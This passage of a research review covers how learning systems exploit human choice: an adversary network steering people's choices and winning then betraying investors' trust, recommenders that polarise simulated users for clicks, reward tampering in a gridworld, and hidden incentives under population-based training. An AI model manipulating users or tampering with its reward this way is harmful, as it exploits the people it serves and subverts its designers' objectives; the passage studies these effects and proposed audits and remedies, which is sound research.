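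As long as k is below 1, the error shrinks with each round, but it can shrink slowly. Suppose every viewer would give the programme the same rating, each sees the average so far, and the system's first prediction is one star too high and counts as one rating. After 100 ratings, the average would be 0.01 stars too high without anchoring, but 0.11 stars too high with k at 0.5.

The distortion becomes permanent if a learner can choose the number on display and receives reward for high ratings. Because the effect is linear, even a small exaggeration increases its reward. Adding half a star to the current average raises the next rating by a quarter of a star. That rating raises the average, the learner adds half a star again, and in the long run ratings settle half a star too high. By then the displayed number is a full star too high, and viewers may well stop trusting it. The pull depends on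 how reliable the number seems, so a learner that exaggerated too much would weaken its own anchor. A learner that plans ahead would therefore have a reason to exaggerate less than a myopic one.

### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

In the pricing models, the researchers specify the anchor effect in advance and the algorithm estimates only its size. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) asked in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* whether a program could find weaknesses in human choice without a theory of what those weaknesses are. Their method has three steps.

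First, they collect data from people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fit a *recurrent neural network* to it. Such a network keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that it updates after every event, so its predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far. Its inputs are the person's last choice, the reward for that choice and what is now on the screen, and it predicts the probability of each possible next choice.

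In the second step, a reinforcement learner, which the researchers call the *adversary*, interacts with the network instead of with real people. The adversary controls some feature of the task, such as when rewards arrive, and gets a reward whenever the network makes the choice that the researchers have set as the target. Training on real people would take far too long, because the adversary needs hundreds of thousands of steps. In the third step, new participants face the trained adversary. In two of the three tasks, the network runs in the background, tracks each participant's choices and passes its internal state to the adversary, which can then adapt to that person.

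In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Psychologists call this a bandit task. Before each choice, the adversary program decided whether left would pay and whether right would pay. Its aim was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so always choosing left would have earned as much as always choosing right.

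Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to existing data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others recruited online. The online participants chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal payouts. The simulated people chose it on 76.4% of trials.

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary used up its quota by assigning rewards to the other square, where they would probably go unseen. From then on, it rewarded the target less often, but enough to sustain the habit, and increased the rewards again whenever the person strayed. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. For them, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square right after each such visit, when they were unlikely to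 choose it again.

These tactics depend on how people in particular learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning programs, and those programs chose the target 73.4% of the time. Q-learners chose it only 55.2% of the time against the adversary trained on human data. The model of human choice chose it 58.1% of the time against the adversary trained on Q-learners.

The second task measured lapses of self-control. On each of 350 trials, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar if it was a "go" shape and hold back if it was a "no-go" shape. Go shapes made up 90% of trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the participant's responses. The network was trained on data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. In the test, 139 new participants made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random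 order. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors. The adversary placed more of the no-go shapes late in the task, when people are more prone to press by mistake, but spread them out enough to keep participants from becoming alert. The effect was modest, at about two extra errors in 350 trials, but the adversary had little control over the task.

The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round the participant, as the investor, receives 20 units of money and passes any part of it to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples that amount, and the adversary returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Both learned from a network fitted to data from 232 people who had played against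 random repayments.

The money-maximising adversary, tested on 209 people, earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. It made generous repayments at first, returning up to 75% to people who had invested very little. Later it cut repayments sharply, and it returned nothing in the last round, when there was no further investment to gain. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, produced a smaller earnings gap between the players than either of the others. It also made high early repayments to people who invested little, because very small investments leave the players unequal whatever the trustee returns.

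The trust game has the same structure as the pricing example. The early repayments, like the planner's high first price, give up some immediate reward to influence the other party and gain from it later. In the trust game, though, nobody gave the program a formula for trust. The data from human players contained their patterns of trust, and the adversary found a way to use them.

It is less clear that these tasks reveal *biases*. Someone who has had several rewards from the left square and none from the right has evidence that left is better. The inference is wrong because the rewards depend on the person's own behaviour, which participants had no particular reason to suspect. An investor who trusts a generous partner is not obviously irrational either. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the patterns in their network as implicit generalisations of the traditional cognitive biases, and leave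 the exact relationship to future research. Their experiments directly establish that people have predictable habits of choice, and that a program can learn to exploit them from data alone.

### Who is susceptible, and a proposed audit

People differ in how easily such an adversary can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues return to the two-square and go/no-go tasks with a recurrent network of four internal units, small enough to inspect. When this kind of network receives the same event repeatedly, such as the person choosing a certain square and getting nothing, its predicted preference settles at a constant value, called a *fixed point*. George and colleagues compare the fixed points of people under ordinary conditions with those of people facing an adversary.

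For unrewarded choices of one square, the fixed point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, where 0 means indifference. A slight preference one way became odds of about three to one the other way. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not move significantly. This fits the adversary's tactics in the earlier simulations, where it saved rewards by teaching people to stay with the target even when it gave no reward.

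George and colleagues classify 36% of the participants as resistant, and these people were close to indifferent at baseline. Across all participants, the baseline fixed point predicted susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60, which leaves nearly two thirds of the variation between people unexplained. Even this correlation may overstate how well the baseline predicts susceptibility. If susceptibility means the shift away from baseline, as its units suggest, then anyone whose baseline estimate happens to be too low will also seem to have shifted more. This error produces a negative correlation even if nothing about a person predicts their susceptibility.

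George and colleagues derive an audit for commercial systems from these results. An auditor would fit the small network to each user's behavioural records, extract the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point has drifted outside the natural range. They also suggest identifying susceptible users before any manipulation begins, though a company could use the same measurement to decide whom to target.

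The work should be treated as preliminary. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists it twice in its 2026 programme, under the same title but with different abstracts. Neither listing names a track, so it is unclear whether the work is a full conference paper or a workshop poster. The abstracts also differ on the main point. In one, adversaries "reshape the entire attractor landscape" of human decisions, while in the other they change only specific parts of it. The unchanged fixed points for rewarded choices support the second description.

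The audit would be harder to apply to a product than to a choice between two squares. It requires a record of how people behave when nobody is steering them, which a platform that has personalised its pages from the first visit doesn't have. It also requires a clear division between rewarded and unrewarded choices, which exists when a smiling face is worth one cent but not when someone spends an evening scrolling through videos. A user's fixed point could also drift because the user has discovered something they like.

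### From laboratory tasks to products

After the experiments, CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him calling the research "theoretical" and its possible implications "quite staggering". Both descriptions are fair, because some parts of the work apply to products much better than others.

The method is the part that carries over best from the laboratory, because its most laborious step there was collecting records of human choices, and large platforms already have many of these. Dezfouli and colleagues list this as an advantage, since the network needs only data from ordinary use. The main weakness they identify is that an adversary pushes people into situations that are rare in ordinary use, where the network's predictions may be poor. This may partly explain why the adversary did worse against people than against simulations in the first task, though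 they suggest that differences between the groups of participants also played a role. A platform could reduce the problem by running the adversary, adding the new responses to its data and fitting the network again. Dezfouli and colleagues propose such a cycle for designing experiments and conjecture that it will often converge.

The tactics could also carry over. A food delivery app might promise two restaurants 25 discount vouchers each per customer, then send one restaurant's vouchers at dinner time and the other's just after the customer has eaten. Both restaurants would get what the app promised, but the customer would come to associate deals with the first. An equal quota would not protect the second restaurant, just as it did not prevent the 70% result.

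Effects of this size may not carry over to real apps. Participants had no reason to care which square they chose, whereas people usually come to an app with some idea of what they want, and a customer who dislikes the first restaurant's food will not order it seven times out of ten. The adversary also had complete control over the rewards in a short task with small stakes. App users can leave, compare prices or ask a friend, and they have months to notice a pattern. But more time also helps the program, which can collect far more than 100 choices from each person. The experiments can't show whether the users' advantages or the program's extra data would matter more, and the evidence from live feeds, which a later section covers, concerns different outcomes.

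In the first two tasks, the researchers specified the behaviour the adversary should induce by rewarding it when people chose the target or made mistakes. Few companies would set such an objective. The trust game is closer to ordinary commerce because the reward was the money the trustee earned. Nobody instructed the adversary to win people's trust and then break it. It learned to do so because this strategy earned more money over ten rounds with a known last round.

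## User tampering: a causal definition and a simulated test

The adversary in the trust game changed what investors expected of it, but not how much they wanted money. A recommender that serves the same reader for months might also change what the reader wants or thinks, if people with certain opinions click more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested in 2019 that recommenders could become more successful by changing their users to be more predictable. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named the problem, defined it formally and tested it on simulated users. A revised version appeared under the same title at a conference on AI and ethics (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023).

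### How a causal influence diagram works

The definition uses a *causal influence diagram*, a fuller version of the cause-and-effect diagram for the subscription bandit. It has three kinds of node:

- **Decision nodes** (squares) are the choices the system makes.
- **Utility nodes** (diamonds) are the quantities whose sum the system tries to maximise, such as the reward at each step.
- **Chance nodes** (circles) are everything else that matters to the problem, such as a user's mood or the number of clicks so far.

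An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the arrow's source can affect that node. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, shows what the system knows when it chooses. The arrows may not form a loop, so a repeating process needs a new copy of every node at each step.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if no chain of arrows leads from X to Y in such a diagram, X cannot affect Y. If there is a chain, X may affect Y but doesn't have to. The diagram can therefore prove that a system has no reason to influence something, but not that it has one.

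### Alice, Bob and the missing variable

Evans and Kasirzadeh start from a Markov decision process. At step t the recommender sees a state Sₜ, a record of how the user has responded to recent posts. It then takes an action Aₜ, showing a post, and the record changes to Sₜ₊₁. Comparing the two records shows whether the user clicked, which determines the reward Rₜ. A diagram with only these nodes looks complete, because under the Markov assumption the current state contains everything relevant about the past.

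They illustrate what it leaves out with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform. Each has seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, so the recommender has identical records for both. But Alice clicked because politics interests her, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the recommender then shows both an article about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click. The records and the action are the same, so something outside the records must explain the difference.

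Evans and Kasirzadeh add it as a chance node θₜ, which stands for the user's preferences, opinions and interests at step t. The recommender never observes it directly. For the first post, the diagram now has these arrows:

| Arrows | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S₁ → A₁ (dotted) | The recommender sees the record before it chooses a post. |
| S₁, A₁ and θ₁ → S₂ | The new record depends on the old one, the post and the user's opinions. |
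| S₁ and S₂ → R₁ | The change in the record shows whether the user clicked. |
| θ₁ → θ₂ | Opinions carry over from one step to the next. |
| A₁ → θ₂ | What the user sees can affect later opinions. |

The chain A₁ → S₂ → R₁ is harmless. The recommender shows a post, the user clicks on it, and the reward arrives. But once the diagram includes the second post, there is also a chain through the user's opinions:

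A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

The first post changes the user's opinions, which affect whether the user clicks on the second post, and that click is the second reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that designers can't remove either of the links this chain depends on. What people read affects their opinions, whatever the software does. Those opinions affect the record as long as it includes responses to earlier posts, and the learner needs those responses to plan ahead.

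### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a thought experiment to ask whether a system has a use for controlling a variable X. Suppose the system makes its best decision, but X turns out as if the system had decided differently, while the decision's other effects stay the same. If this would change the expected total reward, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. Formally, there is such an incentive if, for every optimal policy,

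E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the total reward, o is what the system has observed, d is some other decision, and X_d is the value X would take under d. U(X_d) is what the total reward would be if X had that value and everything X does not affect stayed the same.

For example, suppose a left-wing user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on right-wing posts with probability 0.1. Seeing one right-wing post raises the probability of clicking on left-wing posts to 0.44. With two posts left to show, the best policy is to show two left-wing posts, for 0.8 expected clicks. If the first post were left-wing but changed the user's opinions as a right-wing post would, the expected number of clicks would be 0.4 + 0.44 = 0.84. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. But actually showing a right-wing post first would be worse than the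 best policy, with only 0.1 + 0.44 = 0.54 expected clicks. As Carroll and colleagues note, a system that has an incentive will not necessarily act on it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Their proof covers diagrams with a single decision, but a recommender makes many. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) fix the system's later policy in advance, so that only the present choice counts as a decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) leaves a full treatment of these incentives with several decisions to future work. The lack of one matters little for user tampering, because the chain through θ₂ is still there when the later choices are fixed.

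### Learnable and exploited tampering

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's terms, a system has an *instrumental goal* to change a variable in a certain way if it has an instrumental control incentive on that variable and the change would raise its expected reward. They use this in the first of two definitions:

- User tampering is **learnable** for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the variables θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on.
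- A recommender **exploits** user tampering if and only if there is a state s in which π(s) ≠ π′(s).

In the definition of exploitation, π is the policy the recommender has learned, and π′ is the policy the same learning process would have produced if Aₜ had no effect on θₜ₊₁ (written Aₜ ⊥ θₜ₊₁). The recommender exploits tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect people's opinions. A recommender can fail to exploit learnable tampering, for instance because it has too little data to discover the effect.

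The bandit that preselects the annual subscription meets neither definition. The preselected plan doesn't change what buyers want, so cutting any causal link from the plan to their preferences wouldn't change the default the bandit settles on.

### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

User tampering resembles *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate reward tampering with a program that moves around a grid and is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function initially favours rocks by mistake. The program can correct this by visiting a square that represents the user, but it can also step on two other squares, which switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best policy for a standard reinforcement learner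 is to set both values to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

The program in the grid changes what a rock is worth. A recommender can't change what a click is worth, but it can change how likely the user is to click, which is part of the decision process's transition probabilities. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore describe user tampering as tampering with transitions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had considered a similar suspected case, in which social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes", and classed it as reward tampering. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Everitt and colleagues also say that reward tampering depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function. If the reward were a star rating, one could reasonably treat the user as the reward function, because a rating is a judgement of how good something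 was. But a click is only an event that the software counts, so "transitions" seems the better description for a news feed.

The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering rely on an assumption that fails for users. In *direct learning*, the system treats the user's real goal as a fixed unknown and uses the user's feedback as evidence about it. A *counterfactual* agent follows the reward function it would have received if it had followed a safe, fixed policy. A third kind of agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function, while accounting for the possibility that this function will change. The guarantees for all three assume that the user's goal has no direct effect on what happens next. This holds in the grid, where a diamond moves the same way whether or not the user wants diamonds, but not in a recommender, where the user's opinions help determine the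 next click. Each recommendation can also change those opinions, whereas nothing the program does in the grid changes the user's goal.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose a remedy that could still work in principle. They would reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that changing the real user's opinions brings no extra reward. The model must predict what the original user would click on, and they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Evans and Kasirzadeh object that people also change for their own reasons. Someone who develops an interest in politics would keep seeing few political posts because the model would be out of date. To update the model safely, designers would need to distinguish such changes from those the recommender caused, which Evans and Kasirzadeh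 regard as an unsolved problem. As a direction for research, they suggest combining several models. Only the models that represent other interests, such as those of content creators or society, would use reinforcement learning, and a simpler model would represent the user.

### A simulated political feed

To find out whether a learner would discover the route through people's opinions, Evans and Kasirzadeh built a small political news feed. In each episode, the recommender shows one simulated user 30 posts, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor of 0.999 makes the last click worth almost as much as the first. The hidden variable θ consists of the probabilities that the user will click on a post from each source. The five users start with these:

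| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The probabilities change by a single rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing posts have the same effect on a right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing posts. Evans and Kasirzadeh based the rule on research suggesting that social media users can become more polarised when they see a lot of content from the other side. They capped the probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicks on everything from one source seemed unrealistic.

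Under this rule, the recommender can get more clicks by polarising users. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing posts would bring the strong left user to the cap. The expected number of clicks would be 0.7 from those seven posts and 17.25 from the 23 left-wing posts that followed, or about 18 in total, compared with 12 from showing 30 left-wing posts.

The learner has no information about the rule or the click probabilities. Its input is six tallies: how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. Evans and Kasirzadeh trained it with the basic form of Q-learning because that form is guaranteed to converge. The neural-network version that a large platform would need might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering would have earned more reward.

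After training, they ran 10,000 episodes with each user. For the two left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. In the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on.

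For right-wing users, it did the same with the sides reversed. The polarisation rule doesn't apply to centrists, so the learner had nothing to gain from changing the centrist user, and its recommendations mostly followed that user's initial preferences. The three phases also appeared with users who weren't in its training, such as an "extremely left" user with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.05 chance of clicking on any others. The learner had therefore found a strategy that it could apply to new users based on their first few responses.

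Evans and Kasirzadeh also tested a simple baseline, which chooses sources at random for the first third of the episode and then always shows the source with the best click rate so far. It earned similar rewards to the learner. They find this worrying because the learner consistently arrived at the polarising policy when retrained, even though a policy not designed to polarise did about as well. But the baseline also polarises users by accident. About a third of its ten random posts come from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.1 these would raise a click probability of 0.40 to about 0.55. The baseline's rewards therefore include some of the gains from polarisation, so they are a poor guide to what a recommender could earn without polarising users.

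Evans and Kasirzadeh built polarisation into their simulated users, so the simulation is not evidence that real feeds polarise people. It does show that a learner with access only to clicks and tallies can find such an effect and plan to exploit it. Real users whose opinions harden won't necessarily click more often, and a left-wing reader who gets seven right-wing posts in a row may close the app, which the simulated users can't do. Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their model is greatly simplified, and call for simulations with more sources, longer episodes and users who also change for reasons outside the feed.

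Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), followed up with a more detailed model of political opinion, drawing on research in which content can pull people's opinions towards it or push them away. Unlike Evans and Kasirzadeh, Sparr gave some learners rewards designed to encourage manipulation, so the thesis is more about deliberate misuse than accidental tampering. Sparr also says the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening, or that it was even possible with the methods of the time.

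### Hard cases for the definitions

The simulated recommender clearly exploits user tampering. If right-wing posts had no effect on left-wing users, a good policy would not show them for a quarter of the episode. The definition gives odd results in other cases.

On the invented news site, a serial turns some occasional readers into regulars. A learner that plans far enough ahead shows the serial, but if reading it had no effect on people's later interests, the learner would show the celebrity story instead. Because the two policies differ, the learner exploits user tampering, even if the serial is the best journalism on the site. Restraint can count as tampering too. If exaggerated headlines get more clicks than honest ones but gradually put readers off the news, a planning learner may choose honest headlines to keep readers interested. It would choose the exaggerated ones if headlines didn't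 affect readers' later interest.

Carroll and colleagues criticise Evans and Kasirzadeh's approach for treating all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Their counterexample is a reinforcement learner that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what students know and believe, and students can meaningfully consent to this. The criticism is right if "user tampering" implies something bad. One can also use the term neutrally, for gaining reward by changing people, and ask separately whether the change was harmful.

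The definition doesn't cover every way a recommender can change its users. Suppose that left-wing readers become more extreme by reading left-wing posts, and that a recommender shows them these posts because they click on them. It would show them the same posts even if the posts had no effect on their opinions, so it isn't exploiting that effect, but the readers still become more extreme. Farquhar and colleagues, whose training method removes the incentive to control variables such as users' opinions, also warn that a system without this incentive may still change people systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else.

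Ties between equally good policies cause a more technical problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender to a user who wants either comedy or drama. This user watches anything that matches that preference, but also anything addictive. A "helpful" policy that always matches the preference and a "manipulative" one that always shows addictive content therefore earn the same maximum reward, and a learner may end up with either by chance. Training once with the link from recommendations to opinions and once without it could then produce different policies by chance, and the definition of exploitation would count the difference as tampering. It would also count a difference in a single state that the recommender hardly ever reaches, where its estimates are mostly noise.

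Ward and colleagues face a similar problem in their behavioural test for intention, which checks whether a system changes its policy when some outcome is guaranteed anyway. They prove that the test agrees with their main definition of intention for an optimal system, provided that the system prefers one policy to another only when the first earns strictly more. The definition of exploitation would be better with a similar condition, that π earn strictly more than π′ in the real world, where recommendations do affect opinions. The polarising recommender would still meet the definition, but a difference that came from a tie would not. The condition would not exclude the serial or the honest headlines, because they do earn more.

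Ward and colleagues' example also differs from user tampering because nothing the recommender shows changes whether the user prefers comedy or drama. Even the policy they call manipulative is therefore closer to bias exploitation.

How much counts as tampering also depends on what θ contains. Evans and Kasirzadeh treat preferences, opinions and beliefs as interchangeable, and their simulation represents them all with three click probabilities. The distinctions may not matter much for a polarised voter, but they do for the seller who charges a high first price to raise customers' idea of what is normal. This seller tampers with customers if θ includes their beliefs about prices, but only exploits an anchor if θ is limited to what they want. Whether a feed tampers when it warns people about a flood and then gets more clicks on its weather reports also depends on whether θ includes beliefs.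 Splitting θ into a node for beliefs and a node for preferences would help, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that the two can always be cleanly separated.

The definition is also hard to apply to a working platform. In a simulation, researchers can remove the effect of recommendations on opinions and retrain the learner. Nobody can do that with real users, so an auditor would first need a reliable model of how the platform's users change.

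### Do deployed recommenders plan ahead?

A recommender rewarded only for the next click has no incentive to tamper, because changing the user's opinions affects only later rewards. Evans and Kasirzadeh nevertheless say that the "commercially dominant" designs of recommenders based on reinforcement learning can learn to tamper. Their claim covers only that family of systems, and other work suggests that much of the industry still uses simpler ones. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that recommenders commonly predict how likely a user is to engage briefly with each item and show the item with the highest probability. *RecoMind* (2025) reports growing interest in reinforcement learning for longer-term goals, but calls the move from existing systems costly and risky.

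Longer-term objectives are in use, though. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) rewards a recommender when people's later behaviour suggests they will keep coming back, and reports that this raised engagement and retention in long-running tests with real users. *Impatient Bandits* describes a podcast recommender built on the hypothesis that good recommendations help people form lasting listening habits. It predicts how strong a new listener's habit will be, rather than waiting 60 days to see whether they stick with a show, and uses that prediction to help choose what to recommend. In tests with real users, this increased their engagement with the app. If a listening habit belongs in θ, a recommender that chooses shows for the habits they create comes close to exploiting user tampering as Evans and Kasirzadeh define it, even if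 the listeners are glad to have found the shows.

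## How far ahead the learner plans, and the incentive to influence

User tampering raises only later rewards, so an obvious safeguard is to keep the learner myopic. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use causal influence diagrams to prove that a learner trained only on the reward for its present action has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward, while an ordinary reinforcement learner has one on all of them. But the theorem assumes that the learner is myopic, and some learners take more of the future into account than their designers intend. It also rules out only influence that raises later rewards, and some influence raises the immediate reward.

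### Incentives that training hides

Suppose a company judges a recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second route *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. The mix of users can change as people who dislike what they see leave, and the interests of those who stay can change too. Such shifts aren't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes its data.

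Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a shift *present* if the shift would improve the learner's performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn to cause the shift more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. Making a learner myopic is one way to hide an incentive. The later gains still exist, but training does not credit them to the action that produced them. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether a change elsewhere in the training process could reveal the incentive again.

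One of their tests is a repeated game in which the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward but subtracts 1 from the next, so a learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect. Defecting therefore counts as a pass in this test, since steady cooperation would mean that later rewards are shaping the learner's choices. In a companion test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict.

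Simple myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop called *population-based training*, which engineers use to tune a learner's settings. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic and the rewards were the same, but large populations often failed. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent replacements.

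Krueger and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the outer loop compares learners at the end of each interval, when those that cooperated earlier are already collecting the benefit, so it copies them. This can't be the whole explanation, because some populations failed even with a replacement after every round. The second is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards, even though each would have earned more at that moment by defecting.

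Two further experiments support these explanations. An outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This learner values each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. Because the learner tends to repeat itself, its average for cooperating comes mostly from rounds after cooperation, where the reward is 0, and its average for defecting comes mostly from rounds after defection, where the reward is −0.5, so cooperating looks better. The Q-learning result is fragile, though. Krueger and colleagues had to start the learner with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a previous move of "cooperate", and without such a start it always learned to defect. Even so, the result shows that setting the discount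 factor to 0 doesn't by itself guarantee myopic behaviour.

### Swapping learners between environments

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, and the two are competing to be copied. In the game, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple learners, although groups of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when learners were replaced after every round. With swapping, Q-learning passed in every run.

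Swapping did not work on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The site's recommender predicts which article a user will click on and puts that article at the top of the page. Seeing it there increases that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Interests and the mix of users therefore shift whatever the recommender does, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would make them shift more.

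Across 20 matched pairs of runs, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner than ordinary training, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Typically, a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

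Swapping had no noticeable effect on this drift, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the site become less alike over time, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. A real service would have the same problem if it rotated recommenders between groups of people, since the groups would differ from the start.

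### Long horizons in commercial recommenders

Few companies describe population-based training of their recommenders, but many have another kind of outer loop, in which they test a new version on some users for several weeks and keep it if the results are good. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes an example from Pinterest, a site where people collect images. Its engineers began to penalise images that people opened and left within a second. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. The engineers lowered the threshold for those users to half a second, ran a month-long test and got better results for both less active and more active users. This process selects for effects that take weeks to appear, even if each version has a short horizon.

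A long horizon can also enter through the number that a myopic system predicts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper with the same lead author as the earlier work on manipulation, take YouTube in 2016 as their example. It chose each video separately, but by the watch time it expected over the whole session. They show what happens when a company repeatedly retrains such a system:

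1. The system predicts a long-term result, such as watch time, for every item it could show, and shows the item with the highest prediction.
2. The company records what users go on to do.
3. It retrains the system on these records and starts again.

The records measure the long-term value of the system's current policy, and choosing the option with the highest prediction improves that policy. Reinforcement learning finds optimal policies by alternating between these two steps. If the predictions are accurate enough, the supposedly myopic system ends up with the policy a long-term planner would find. On the invented news site, it would learn to show the serial, because its records would link the serial to more clicks in the following weeks. Carroll and colleagues warn that real predictions are noisy, that users change for other reasons, and that companies filter and reorder recommendations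 afterwards, so the argument shows only a tendency.

Pinterest's rankers work much like this. They use no reinforcement learning, but they predict how many images a person will save, download or capture in the rest of the session, with more weight on what happens sooner. This increased the number of successful sessions (those with at least one meaningful action) by 0.24% among core users and 0.48% among others. The engineers also doubled the weight of training examples where someone engaged with an image unlike their established interests. The share of weekly users who used the site for two or more purposes then rose by 0.18%. Some of these people may have acquired a new interest and others may have found images for one they already had, but the test could not distinguish the two cases.

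Other recent tests have compared shorter and longer horizons more directly. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also from Pinterest, describes ranking images partly by whether people would come back to them after saving them. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *RecoMind* reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. A reinforcement learner that planned for the whole session got 15.81% more views of at least ten seconds than a policy that looked one step ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a learner optimized for lasting relationships between viewers and creators increased watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. These tests are good evidence that longer horizons increase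 engagement. None measured what users wanted before and after the test, so they cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from changing preferences.

### A decision process in which the user's judgement changes

Carroll and colleagues define a *dynamic reward Markov decision process* to represent a person who comes to value the same recommendation differently. An ordinary Markov decision process can't represent this change because it has a single reward function. The dynamic version adds a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the person's evaluation of a step from state s to state s′ by action a. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state. A cognitive state is broader than a preference because it includes whatever affects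 the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and moods.

Someone then has to decide which cognitive state should judge each step, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. A recommender rewarded for clicks in effect uses *real-time reward*, in which the person's current state judges the current step. Over a horizon of H steps, it maximises the expected value of

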